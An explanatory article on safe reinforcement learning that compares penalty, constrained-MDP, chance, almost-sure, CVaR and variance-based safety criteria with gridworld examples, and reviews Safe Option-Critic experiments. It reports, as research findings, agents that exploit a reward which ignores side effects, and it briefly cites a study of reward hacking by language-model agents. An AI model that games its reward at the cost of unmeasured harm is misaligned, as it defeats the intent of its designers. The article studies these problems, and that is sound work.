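# Trading off safety against reward in safe reinforcement learning: grid worlds and continuous benchmarks

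## What safe reinforcement learning asks of an agent

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much of a numerical reward as it can. In safe reinforcement learning, the agent must also meet some standard of safety. García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, describe the subject as learning to maximise reward in problems where reasonable performance or respect for safety constraints matters "during the learning and/or deployment processes". This description leaves open what the standard is and when it applies, and researchers have answered both questions in different ways. Reward and safety often conflict. For example, a delivery robot that keeps its distance from people arrives later than one that passes close to them. Much of the research measures how much reward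 an agent loses by meeting a safety standard.

### The vocabulary, on one small grid

An agent moves through a grid of three rows and five columns, a kind of environment researchers call a gridworld. It starts at the left end of the middle row, and the goal is at the right end of the same row. Halfway between them is a hazard, such as a wet patch of floor. The rewards follow those in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which presents a widely used set of gridworlds built at DeepMind. The agent gets −1 for every step, to encourage speed, and +50 for entering the goal.

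A state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. In this grid, the state is the cell where the agent stands, so there are 15 states. The actions are up, down, left and right. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and it gives the probability of each action in each state. The agent receives a reward after every action. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode, which is one run from the start to the goal. Going straight through the wet patch takes four steps and gives a return of 46, while going around it takes six steps and gives 44. The states, the actions, the rewards and the probabilities of moving from one state to another make up a Markov decision process (MDP). "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action.

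Many algorithms also use a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks each reward for every step of delay. With γ at 0.9, the straight route is worth about 33 and the detour about 25. Discounting therefore widens the gap from 2 points to 8 and strengthens the incentive to take the short cut. The figures below leave discounting out.

The value function gives, for each state, the return that the agent can expect from there on if it follows a particular policy. Along the straight route the values are 46, 47, 48 and 49. An agent has to estimate these numbers from experience, and it commonly does so with the temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between a value estimate and the estimate made one step later:

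δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

Here r is the reward just received, and V(s) and V(s′) are the estimated values of the old and new states. Suppose the agent values the starting cell at 40 and the next cell at 47. It steps right, receives −1, and computes a TD error of −1 + 47 − 40 = 6. Its estimate for the starting cell was too low, so the algorithm raises it a little. Once the estimates are right, the TD error is zero everywhere if each action has only one possible outcome. If outcomes vary, the errors keep scattering around zero however long the agent trains.

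### Why an agent cuts through the hazard

The rewards above don't include a penalty for the wet patch, so an agent that maximises return walks through it, earning 46 points instead of the detour's 44. Adding a penalty for damage changes this only if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the patch damages the robot on one crossing in a hundred, and the designer subtracts 100 points whenever that happens. The average penalty is then 1 point per crossing, so the straight route still has an expected return of 45 and the agent keeps crossing. An agent that maximises average return accepts a rare bad outcome whenever the usual gain is larger than the average penalty. In this grid, the penalty has to exceed 200 points before the detour has the higher expected return.

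Leike and colleagues built the same incentive into an environment about side effects. A box stands in the agent's way, and the quickest route to the goal pushes it into a corner, where the agent can't push it out again. The reward does not depend on where the box ends up. The researchers scored the agent with a separate performance function, hidden from the agent, that subtracted 10 points for a box in a corner. Other work has since used *AI Safety Gridworlds* as a test bed, and *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) lists the scores for this grid. The direct route earns a reward of 45 but a performance of 35, while a detour that pushes the box sideways earns 43 on both. A reward-maximising agent therefore takes the direct route for two extra points of reward. When Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep-learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, on their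 environments, both learned to collect the visible reward quite well but did poorly on the performance functions that differed from it.

### Two ways to write safety into the objective

A designer who knows about the 200-point threshold can simply set the penalty at 201. In a realistic task nobody knows the threshold. Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a 2019 paper from OpenAI, point out that there is no way to check before training which penalty will produce the wanted level of safety. Too small a penalty gives an unsafe agent, and too severe a penalty may give one that learns nothing. They propose instead to give safety a signal of its own. Alongside the reward, the environment emits a cost whenever the agent does something that counts as unsafe, and the designer sets a cost limit, d, on the expected cost per episode. The result is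 a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP):

maximise E[R] over all policies, subject to E[C] ≤ d

R is the return, C is the sum of costs over the episode, and E is the average over many episodes. A task may have several costs, each with its own limit.

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), the announcement that accompanied the paper, describes a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fine is fixed and the pay is high enough, reckless driving can be the most profitable policy. Under a constraint, the designer chooses an acceptable collision rate instead of a fine, and the training algorithm raises the fine until the car meets that rate.

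In the small grid, let each entry into the wet patch cost 1. With d = 0 the best policy is the detour, with a return of 44. With d = 1 the limit no longer binds and the agent goes straight. With d = 0.5 the best policy picks one of the two routes at random at the start, with equal probability, for an average return of 45. A deterministic policy can't do this, because it would cross the patch either always or never. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, trace the general result to the mathematician Eitan Altman, who showed in 1999 that a finite CMDP has an optimal policy that stays the same over time but may need to randomise. Because the limit applies to the average cost, an agent that walks through the hazard half the time counts as safe at d = 0.5. Whether that is tolerable depends on the hazard.

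The older alternative keeps a single objective and subtracts a term for risk. García and Fernández write it as

maximise E[R] − βω over all policies

where ω is some measure of risk and β is the weight on it. A common choice for ω is the variance of the return, which is high when outcomes differ widely from one episode to the next. Take the grid with the 1-in-100 chance of damage and the 100-point penalty. The straight route has a mean of 45 and a variance of 99, while the detour has a mean of 44 and no variance, so any β above about 0.01 tips the agent towards the detour.

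Ray and colleagues reject this approach. They argue that measures based only on the return, including variance, conflate how well the agent does its task with how safely it does it. The grid example supports them on one point. If the wet patch did the same damage on every crossing and the reward left that damage out, the straight route would have zero variance and would count as perfectly safe. Someone also has to choose β in advance, which is the same problem the fine had. But unlike a cost function, the risk term doesn't require anyone to list the hazards, an advantage the objection leaves out.

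Critics of using constraints say that a badly written cost function can produce an unsafe agent just as a badly written reward can, so constraints only move the problem of specifying what people want. In reply, Ray and colleagues conjecture that algorithms can learn cost functions from human data, as they already learn rewards, and that a rule such as not striking a human should carry over from one task to the next far better than a reward for assembling a particular product. This is reasonable for hazards that people can name.

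### Tabular and continuous environments

With 15 states and four actions, the small grid has 60 state–action pairs. Environments like this are called tabular because an algorithm can keep a separate table entry for each pair. If the transition probabilities are also available, a computer can work out the best policy exactly. Kushwaha and colleagues describe how to turn a finite CMDP into a linear programme, an optimisation problem whose objective and constraints are all linear. The reward given up for safety can then be calculated exactly. Here, the detour loses 2 of 46 points, a little over 4 percent.

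A table cannot list every state of a robot whose position, speed and joint angles vary continuously, so agents in these environments use a neural network instead. The network takes in sensor readings, outputs actions or value estimates, and generalises from the situations in its training to new ones. Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks from Ray and colleagues, also rearranges the obstacles at random at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot rely on memorised paths. The learned policy is an approximation, and the true optimum is unknown. If a constrained agent gets 20 percent less reward than an agent trained on reward alone, safety may require giving up that much reward in that task, or the algorithm may have missed a better safe policy. The scores alone are not enough to tell which.

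Researchers use both kinds of environment because each makes up for the other's limitations. Leike and colleagues argue that gridworlds simplify learning and keep out confounding factors. They also treat gridworlds as a minimum check, because an algorithm that behaves unsafely on a 10-by-10 grid is unlikely to do better in a complicated world where testing is hard. Passing the check proves much less than failing it, since each performance function is designed for one environment and need not generalise to another instance of the same problem. Continuous tasks test whether a method still works despite the errors that neural networks introduce. In *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2022) note that much work covers tabular and linear CMDPs, whereas work on high-dimensional continuous ones is fairly new.

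### Safety of the final policy and safety during training

An agent may have many accidents while learning a harmless policy. Cliff walking, a standard teaching example, illustrates this. The agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, receiving −1 per step and −100 for a fall, and explores by taking a random action one time in ten. The Q-learning algorithm values each action as if the best actions will follow it. It learns the shortest path, along the cliff edge, and the agent's random steps repeatedly send it over. The Sarsa algorithm values actions according to what the agent actually does next, including random steps. It learns a longer path away from the edge, so the agent falls less often and earns more reward during training. Once exploration stops, Q-learning has the better policy, because its path is shorter and the agent no longer takes the random steps that made it fall.

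Random exploration is hard to avoid. García and Fernández observe that an agent with no outside knowledge has to visit an undesirable state before it can label the state as undesirable. Such an agent therefore can't be completely safe during training, and methods that aim for complete safety use outside knowledge, such as demonstrations, a teacher's advice or a component that blocks dangerous actions.

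How much safety during training matters depends on where the training happens. A simulated robot can crash a million times and waste only computing time. OpenAI describes, by contrast, a factory arm that starts its training by flailing at random while people work nearby. Ray and colleagues expected simulators to prove inadequate for tasks that involve close contact with humans, and training to move into the real world as a result. They therefore recommend measuring every algorithm by the return of its final policy, the cost of that policy, and the average cost over the whole of training. The last measurement is necessary because the CMDP formula defines which policies are acceptable but not how an agent should behave while learning one.

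### A short history

Penalising risk is the older of the two approaches. In 1972 Howard and Matheson published *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes*, which replaced the expected reward with its certain equivalent, the sure amount that a decision maker would accept in place of the gamble. For mild risk aversion, this is close to the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The theory of constrained Markov decision processes developed in operations research. *Denumerable constrained Markov decision processes and finite approximations* (1994) extended it to problems with countably many states and actions, and Altman's 1999 work became the usual reference. Meanwhile, reinforcement learning researchers tried other safety criteria, such as the worst possible return or the probability of ending in an error state. In 2015 García and Fernández found that the field had no settled way to classify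 its methods, and sorted them into those that change the objective and those that change how the agent explores.

Shared benchmarks came next, with the DeepMind gridworlds in 2017 and Safety Gym in 2019. Ray and colleagues had hoped to make constraints the standard formalism, and by 2026 Kushwaha and colleagues could describe the CMDP as the prevalent one. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) uses the gridworlds in a way their designers did not plan for, presenting them as text to language models. The prompt contains the grid, the agent's identity and the available actions but does not describe the goal, the rewards or the hazards, so the models have to explore rather than recall the rules.

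## Choosing what counts as safe

A limit on expected cost constrains the agent's behavior on average. A designer can also apply the limit to every episode, to every step or only to the worst episodes, and some safety criteria don't use a cost at all. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common forms of constraint and shows which can replace which. The choice of criterion matters because two sensible criteria can lead to opposite policies in the same environment.

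### Four routes to one goal

Take a grid in which the agent earns 20 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step, with no discounting. Each entry into a hazard emits a cost of 1, which the reward leaves out. The agent has four routes:

- LEDGE runs beside the hazard and takes four steps. On 5 percent of trips the agent slips into the hazard once, and getting out takes two more steps.
- NOISY takes six steps and crosses a harmless cell that pays +10 or −10 with equal chance.
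- HAZARD takes three steps and always goes through the hazard.
- DETOUR takes ten steps, and nothing else happens on the way.

| Route | Mean return | Lowest return | Variance of return | Expected cost | Chance of any violation | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEDGE | 15.9 | 14 | 0.19 | 0.05 | 5% | 1 |
| NOISY | 14 | 4 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HAZARD | 17 | 17 | 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| DETOUR | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

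An unconstrained agent takes the HAZARD route. The comparisons below treat each route as a complete policy and exclude policies that choose between routes at random.

### Limits on average cost

Under the CMDP limit on expected total cost, E[C] ≤ d, the best route at d = 0.1 is LEDGE. At d = 0, LEDGE exceeds the limit and the best route is NOISY, which beats DETOUR by 4 points. NOISY's return varies widely, but this makes no difference because the constraint applies only to cost.

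The constraint also doesn't account for how cost is spread over episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this clear about its own safety guarantee. With high probability, every policy the algorithm tries during learning will meet the limit on average, but a single run of such a policy can still exceed it.

Many algorithms discount costs during training, so later violations count for less. With a discount factor of 0.99, a hazard entered at step 500 counts less than a hundredth as much as one entered at the start.

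Wachi, Shen and Sui list two close relatives of this constraint. A state constraint names a set of unsafe states and limits the expected time the agent spends in them. It is the same formula with a cost of 1 in those states and 0 elsewhere, so it doesn't distinguish a slight intrusion from a serious one. The other relative limits the expected cost at each step t:

E[c_t] ≤ d_t for every t

Here c_t is the cost at step t, and the limit d_t may change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. LEDGE passes with a limit of 0.1 at every step because the chance of a slip at any one step is at most 5 percent. But fixed limits on single steps ignore how costs add up, so a ten-step route with a 10 percent risk at every step would also pass, even though its expected total cost would be 1, as high as HAZARD's.

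### Limits on the chance of a violation

For some hazards the designer cares whether the agent enters them at all, and much less about how often. A joint chance constraint expresses this:

P(the agent enters an unsafe state at any time) ≤ δ

With δ = 0.1 the best route is again LEDGE, and with δ = 0.01 it is NOISY. These match the choices under expected cost only because no route enters the hazard more than once. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) makes the two constraints coincide by ending each episode as soon as the agent reaches an error state, such as a temperature or pressure so high that a chemical plant may explode. The total cost of an episode is therefore either 0 or 1, and its average equals the probability of failure.

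They tried this on a grid of 36 cells, 11 of them error states, where moves went in an unintended direction 21 percent of the time. The designers set a limit of 13 percent on the risk of ending in an error state. The policy that maximised value alone exceeded that limit from two of the starting cells and had an average value of 0.46. The policy that minimised risk stayed within the limit from every ordinary cell and had a value of 0.442, about 4 percent less.

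When episodes continue after a violation, a policy can satisfy one constraint and fail the other. Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, object that a limit on cumulative cost can allow a violation in every run, as long as the total stays low. This happens in the example at d = 1, where HAZARD is acceptable and becomes the best route. They argue that in autonomous driving even a single collision is unacceptable. The cost limit can also be the stricter of the two. If a slip from LEDGE took the agent over four hazard cells instead of one, the expected cost would be 0.2 and LEDGE would fail a limit of 0.1, but the chance of a violation would still be 5 percent.

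Counting each unsafe step as one violation, a designer can nevertheless keep the probability of any violation below δ by keeping the expected number of violations below δ, because the probability is never larger than the expected number. The reverse doesn't hold, so this method rules out some policies that the chance constraint would allow, which may lower the agent's return. Chen and colleagues show that, for policies flexible enough to represent any behaviour, the loss in return is at most about λδ in long episodes. Here λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the rate at which the best return rises as the limit loosens. The loss is therefore small when δ is small, unless safety is very hard to achieve in that environment, and it is zero at δ = 0.

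Researchers have used expected cost more often, probably in part because it is more convenient. Most algorithms improve a policy by following a gradient, the direction in which a small change to the policy helps most. Chen and colleagues note that for a long time nobody had a usable formula for the gradient of a chance constraint, and they provided one. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) later extended a training method with safety guarantees to chance constraints. They used it to train whole-body skills for a humanoid robot and collision-free flight for a small drone. The policies transferred from simulation to the real machines without further training, although the researchers acknowledge that these experiments don't meet all the assumptions behind their guarantees.

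A chance constraint does not count anything after the first violation, so it gives an agent already in the hazard no incentive to get out quickly.

### Limits that hold in every run

A stricter designer can demand that the total cost stays within the limit almost surely, which means with probability 1:

P(C ≤ d) = 1

LEDGE has an expected cost of only 0.05, but a single slip has a cost of 1, so it fails the almost-sure limit at d = 0.1. The best route is then NOISY, and the stricter constraint reduces the agent's reward by 1.9 points. Wachi, Shen and Sui note that almost-sure constraints usually give more safety and less reward. The value of d still matters, because at d = 1 all four routes satisfy the almost-sure limit and the agent goes back to HAZARD.

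The limit can also apply to each step of every run:

P(c_t ≤ d) = 1 for every t

With d = 0.1 the best route is again NOISY. Kushwaha and colleagues give the torque in a robot's joints as an example, because exceeding the maximum once can do irreversible damage. Another is the dose in a medical treatment, though the constraint doesn't prevent a series of permitted doses from adding up to a harmful total. In another version of the constraint, the limit varies from step to step.

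Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, motivate almost-sure limits with the Mars rovers, for which safety on average is of little use because one mistake may end the mission. They want the limit to hold during training too. Unlike a limit on the average, an almost-sure limit can leave the agent in a state where no action is permitted, for example if the limit is 0.1 and every action has a safety cost of 0.5. Their solution assumes an emergency stop that returns the agent to its starting state. They concede that such a stop can be expensive in hazardous surroundings. This problem applies to their own example, since nobody on Mars can return a rover to its starting point.

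Chance may also make the standard impossible to meet. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, any move can take the agent somewhere other than intended, so the agent has some probability of reaching an error state from every ordinary cell. No policy can therefore satisfy an almost-sure limit of zero.

### Which constraints can replace which

Wachi, Shen and Sui call one form of constraint transformable into another if, for every limit in the first form, some limit in the second allows exactly the same policies. They mainly use a running budget to make these transformations. Suppose an agent may enter the hazard at most twice per episode. It starts with a budget of 2, and each entry reduces the budget by 1. Limiting the total is then equivalent to forbidding, at each step, any action whose cost exceeds the remaining budget. If costs are discounted, the remaining budget is divided by the discount factor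 γ after each step.

An almost-sure limit on the total thus becomes an almost-sure limit on each step, with a threshold that changes as the agent uses up its budget. The agent's state must include the remaining budget, because the agent may be allowed to enter a cell early in an episode but not later. In a grid of 15 cells, a budget of 2 gives 45 states instead of 15, because the remaining budget can be 0, 1 or 2.

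The same reasoning turns a limit on expected total cost into limits on the expected cost of each step. Each step's threshold is the budget the policy has left at that step, on average. These thresholds depend on the policy, so a designer can't write them down before training, and the result is more useful in theory than in practice. Wachi, Shen and Sui nevertheless argue that step limits are the more promising target for future algorithms because they are easier to handle. At the time of their survey, the algorithms in widely used software packages mostly addressed limits on total cost.

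Chance constraints don't fit this scheme exactly, because a limit on an average can only approximate them conservatively, with the loss that Chen and colleagues calculated. The survey also gives no general conversion between average limits and almost-sure ones, but the two are equivalent when the limit on total cost is zero. Costs can't be negative, so their average is zero only if practically every run has zero cost. This is why NOISY is the best route in the example under every form of zero limit.

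### The worst case and the worst tenth

The worst-case criterion, also called minimax, dispenses with averages and limits. It ranks each policy by its worst possible return:

maximise, over all policies, the lowest R that can occur

García and Fernández illustrate the worst-case criterion with a small problem that goes back to Matthias Heger's work in 1994. Leaving aside a later reward common to both, one policy has an average return of 311 and a worst return of 44, while another always returns 310. An agent that maximises the average takes the first policy to gain one point, and a minimax agent takes the second. The minimax criterion is useful here, but it ignores probability, so an outcome that occurs once in a million runs counts as much as a common one. García and Fernández report that when Chris Gaskett tested a minimax version of Q-learning beside a simulated cliff, its extreme pessimism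 could do more harm than good.

In the four-route example, the minimax criterion selects HAZARD because its lowest return is the highest, at 17, compared with 14 for LEDGE, 10 for DETOUR and 4 for NOISY. The criterion guards against low returns, and HAZARD never has one because the reward does not account for the hazard. In Geibel and Wysotzki's grid, the criterion cannot rank policies because they all have the same worst outcome.

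Another version, for a designer who is unsure of the transition probabilities, uses the worst case over plausible models of the environment. Suppose the chance of slipping from LEDGE could be anywhere from 5 to 20 percent. To keep the expected cost below 0.1 under every plausible model, the designer has to assume 20 percent, which rules out LEDGE and leaves NOISY as the best route.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) lies between the average and the worst case. It is the average cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and a designer can limit it like any other cost:

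CVaR_α(C) = (1/α) ∫ q(u) du, with u running from 1 − α to 1, and CVaR_α(C) ≤ d

Here q(u) is the cost that a fraction u of episodes do not exceed. In LEDGE, 5 percent of episodes include a slip, with a cost of 1, and the rest have no cost. Half of the worst tenth of episodes are therefore slips, so LEDGE's CVaR at α = 0.1 is 0.5. That fails a limit of 0.1, which leaves NOISY as the best route. If the designer averages over the worst half of episodes instead, LEDGE's CVaR is exactly 0.1 and it passes. At α = 1, CVaR is the ordinary average, and at α = 0.05 or below, LEDGE's CVaR is the full cost of a slip. Choosing α is therefore as much a safety decision as choosing the limit. CVaR also ignores costs in episodes outside the worst fraction α.

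Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, show that a policy can meet a limit on mean cost and still far exceed it in its worst episodes. A policy with a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten has a mean cost of 10, which is within a limit of 25. Its mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes (CVaR at α = 0.1) is 100. They then measured five standard algorithms on three simulated navigation tasks with a limit of 25. The mean cost over the worst tenth of episodes was between 4.4 and 18.2 times the limit. In most of these cases, the mean over all episodes was also above the limit. One policy with a mean cost of 19 had a CVaR of 139 and less than an eighth of the return of the best policies on the same task.

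Constraining the tail of the cost distribution is an old idea. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) presented algorithms for CVaR and chance constraints, and in its tests their policies had fewer very high-cost outcomes than policies trained on averages. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) also constrains the tail, although Tetteh and Fleming point out that its main benchmark results are still mean costs. Present methods may also be unable to meet a tail limit. When Tetteh and Fleming tightened four kinds of constraint on a navigation task with many hazards, the return fell towards zero while the CVaR stayed above about 130. On simulated running and walking tasks with a speed limit, several methods met the tail limit and kept a high return. Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail can be controlled where episodes that are both safe and rewarding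 are common. However, the methods succeeded only on locomotion tasks and failed only on navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the result.

### Consistent is different from harmless

A designer can also judge safety by consistency, without defining a cost. One criterion is low variance of return. Another is predictability, or how well an observer can foresee the agent's path. *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization* (Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis et al., 2023) measures predictability by the entropy rate, the average uncertainty about the agent's next state.

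Both criteria lead to HAZARD. It has the highest mean return and no variance, so no variance penalty can make another route better. It also follows the same three steps every time, so a penalty on path entropy doesn't lower its score either. Geibel and Wysotzki also observed that, in their grid, a policy that ran into the error states as fast as possible had no higher variance than one that ran to the goal.

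The two consistency criteria disagree about the other routes. NOISY has a variance of 100, but only its reward varies, so an observer can predict the agent's path perfectly. LEDGE has hardly any variance, but it is the only route on which the agent sometimes leaves its usual path.

Cost criteria have the opposite weakness, because they miss hazards that nobody listed. NOISY counts as perfectly safe only because somebody decided that the cell with the random payment was harmless. If the −10 came from a collision with a cyclist, and nobody had listed that as a hazard, expected cost, the chance of a violation and CVaR of cost would all still be zero. The variance would reflect the collisions, which would happen half the time on this route.

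The list of events that a benchmark counts as unsafe can be narrow. *CRAX* (2026), a benchmark for safe reinforcement learning, assigns costs to five kinds of event: touching or entering a hazard, exceeding a set speed, rising above a set height, putting a restricted limb on the ground, and leaving a permitted region. An agent that does damage in any other way incurs zero cost.

Consistency criteria therefore detect erratic outcomes but not harm that happens consistently, and cost criteria detect only harm that somebody has labelled. A designer can combine the two. With a cost limit of zero and a variance limit of 1, only DETOUR qualifies, and it scores 7 points less than the unconstrained agent. With a cost limit of 0.1 and the same variance limit, LEDGE also qualifies, and it scores only 1.1 points less.

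### What speaks for each choice

A cost function is the natural choice when people can list the hazards in advance, as they can for a robot arm with a known torque limit. When they can't, one option is to learn the cost function. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) infers both the cost function and its limit from preferences. A penalty on variance doesn't require a list of hazards, but it helps only if the unforeseen harm affects the reward more in some episodes than in others.

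If people can list the hazards, the choice of constraint depends largely on whether a single violation is tolerable. A limit on expected cost suits harm that accumulates, such as machine wear or time spent above a recommended speed. A crash that ends the mission calls for a chance constraint, or an almost-sure limit if the environment is regular enough to allow one. CVaR is better suited to harm that varies in severity, because a chance constraint treats a scratch and a wreck the same if both count as violations.

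Predictability matters when people have to anticipate what an agent will do, for instance when they share a corridor with a robot. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that standard training gives an agent no incentive to be predictable and often pushes it to randomise its actions to explore. The agent may then surprise people even if it has never exceeded a cost limit. The spread of returns is a poor measure of this kind of predictability, because bystanders see the robot's movements but not its returns. In the example, they could work safely around NOISY even though its return varies by 20 points, but they would have to watch out for LEDGE.

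## Penalising inconsistent outcomes

An agent that should avoid inconsistent outcomes has to estimate, while it is still learning, how inconsistent each action's outcomes are. The temporal-difference (TD) error makes this possible with little extra computation, because most algorithms already calculate it. Once the value estimates are accurate, a wider spread of TD errors around zero means that an action's outcomes are less consistent.

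### Controllability

In 2013 Clement Gehring and Doina Precup used the absolute size of the TD error to define the controllability of a state. An agent that prefers controllable states takes actions whose effects it can foresee. Five years later, Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2018), in *Safe Option-Critic*, replaced the absolute error with the variance:

C = −Var(δ) = −E[δ²]

The two expressions are equal because the average TD error is zero once learning has converged. Controllability is never positive, and zero is the best value. In the four-route example, the step on the NOISY route into the cell that gives a reward of +10 or −10 produces TD errors of 10 and −10, so its controllability is −100. Every other step on that route has a controllability of 0, as does every step on the HAZARD route, because that route does the same harm each time.

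### Options

Safe Option-Critic is designed for agents that act through options, which are courses of action lasting several steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy for choosing basic moves, and a probability of ending in each state. For example, the agent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) moves through a city grid with four options, one for each compass direction. Each option takes the agent to the next intersection in that direction and ends, and a higher-level policy picks the next option.

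Ascari and colleagues wrote these options by hand. The option-critic method, which Pierre-Luc Bacon and colleagues published in 2017, learns them from experience. It is an actor-critic method: one component, the actor, holds the policy, and another, the critic, estimates values that tell the actor which actions to make more likely. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup added controllability to its objective:

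maximise E[Q(s₀, w₀) + ψC(s₀, w₀)]

Here s₀ is the episode's starting state, w₀ is the first option, and Q is the expected return from that state and option. The weight ψ sets how much return the agent should give up for consistency, and ψ = 0 gives the ordinary option-critic.

### From the objective to an update rule

The agent improves its policy by following the gradient of this objective. The gradient of Q is already known from the option-critic, so only the gradient of C is new. Jain, Khetarpal and Precup (2021), in *Safe option-critic*, the journal version of the 2018 paper, derive it as follows. Written out over the possible first actions a, controllability is

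C(s₀, w₀) = −Σ π(a|s₀) δ(s₀, w₀, a)²

where π(a|s₀) is the probability that the option takes action a. Differentiating this product gives one term for the change in the probabilities and another for the change in the TD errors:

∇C = −Σ ∇π(a|s₀) δ² − 2 Σ π(a|s₀) δ∇δ

The second term is zero in their derivation. The TD error depends on the policy through the value of the next state, but that value appears once with a plus sign and again, inside Q, with a minus sign. The two cancel, so ∇δ = 0 and the full gradient is that of the option-critic plus

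−ψ Σ ∇π(a|s₀) δ²

This term makes a first action less likely if its squared TD error is large compared with those of the alternatives. In one experiment, some cells give a random reward with a variance of 225, and ψ is 0.1. Stepping into such a cell then counts against the first action as much as losing 22.5 points of return, in a task where the reward for reaching the goal is 50.

The rule for ending an option doesn't change, because the gradient of C with respect to the ending probabilities is also zero. The choice between options still depends only on expected return. Each option therefore has to learn safe behaviour on its own.

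The algorithm stores the first state, option and action of each episode. After every move it computes the TD error

δ = r + γ[(1 − β)Q(s′, w) + β max Q(s′, w′)] − Q(s, w, a)

where β is the probability that the option ends in the new state s′. The bracket combines the value of continuing with the value of switching to the best option w′. After the first move, the agent stores δ². If it later returns to the same state under the same option, it replaces the stored action and squared error with the new ones. It then corrects its value estimate by a fraction of δ and updates the policy with two terms. One favours the action just taken if that action is better than the option's average, and the other is the penalty on the stored first action. The pseudocode applies this penalty at every step, although it appears only once in the gradient, so its effective weight grows with the length of the episode.

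### Where the penalty falls short

The objective includes only the controllability of the first state and option. On the NOISY route, the coin toss comes several steps after the start, and the first step has a TD error of zero. From a fixed starting cell, the formula therefore doesn't distinguish NOISY from DETOUR. Both navigation experiments by Jain and colleagues start each episode in a random place, which largely fixes the problem because some episodes begin right beside the noisy cells, where the penalty applies to the step that matters. Ascari and colleagues instead assess the whole option, with a critic that estimates the probability that every step will be safe.

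The derivation also averages over the possible next states. Its TD error is the reward received, plus the discounted average value of the next state, minus Q. Since Q is the average reward plus the same discounted average, the TD error reduces to the difference between the reward and its average. The derived penalty therefore depends on noise in the rewards but not on noise in the movement. On the LEDGE route, where the agent sometimes slips but loses exactly 1 point at every step, the penalty would be zero. In the 2018 version, Jain and colleagues also averaged the reward, which makes the derived TD error zero in every case.

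The algorithm in both versions avoids this by using the next state that actually occurred. Slips then count towards the penalty if they lead to a state of different value. If an agent drifts at random between two equally good cells, its TD error is still zero, so making its path predictable requires a different penalty. Using the actual next state also means that the cancellation that removed the second gradient term is no longer exact, so the update only approximates the gradient of the measured variance.

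### Four rooms and a puddle

Jain and colleagues first tested the method in four rooms, a standard grid world with rooms connected by hallways. With probability 0.2, the agent moves in a random direction instead of the intended one. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 50, and ordinary cells give none. A patch of frozen cells in one hallway gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 15. Each agent had four options and trained for 500 episodes, and the researchers repeated the experiment 50 times.

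With a penalty weight of ψ = 0.1, the return varied less from trial to trial than with the ordinary option-critic. This weight also gave the highest mean return of several compared with everything else fixed. In tests, the ordinary agent used the frozen and clear routes about equally often, while the penalised agent favoured the clear one. No single option learned to avoid the frozen patch from everywhere in the grid, but together the options mostly avoided it.

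Slips made little difference to the penalty here. With a discount factor of 0.99, neighbouring cells differ in value by less than a point, so slips add less than 1 to the variance of the TD error, compared with 225 for a frozen cell. The experiment therefore tests noisy rewards and shows little about how the method handles unreliable movements.

The second task, puddle world, is a continuous square with sides of length 1. Each move covers 0.05 along one axis, with random noise of up to 0.025 along both. A square puddle in the middle gives a random reward with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 8, and the goal in the corner again gives 50. With ψ = 0.015 and two options, the return varied less over 50 trials and the agent entered the puddle less often.

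Both tasks are designed so that the unsafe area gives the same average reward as the safe area. Avoiding the unsafe area therefore reduces the agent's return only through discounting, by about 1 percent for each extra step it takes to reach the goal. In four rooms the agent often loses nothing, since the ordinary agent was about equally likely to take either hallway. The experiments show that the agent can find and avoid erratic rewards that an ordinary agent has no reason to avoid. They can't show how much reward it would give up if the erratic route also had the highest average return, as hazardous short cuts often do.

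### Atari games

Video games are a harder test because their noise isn't placed by hand. Jain and colleagues added the penalty to A2OC, a neural-network version of the option-critic, and trained it on three Atari games for 80 million frames. They scored the trained agents on 100 games in each of five runs.

| Game | Weight ψ | Mean score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pacman | 0 | 2285 | 757 |
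| | 0.10 | 2711 | 599 |
| Amidar | 0 | 761 | 204 |
| | 0.10 | 925 | 212 |
| Q*Bert | 0 | 16,881 | 6107 |
| | 0.05 | 17,642 | 3347 |
| | 0.25 | 298 | 134 |

In Ms. Pacman the mean score rose by 19 percent and the standard deviation fell. In Q*Bert the mean rose slightly and the standard deviation fell by 45 percent. In Amidar the penalty raised both the mean and the standard deviation, but the standard deviation fell relative to the mean, from 27 to 23 percent.

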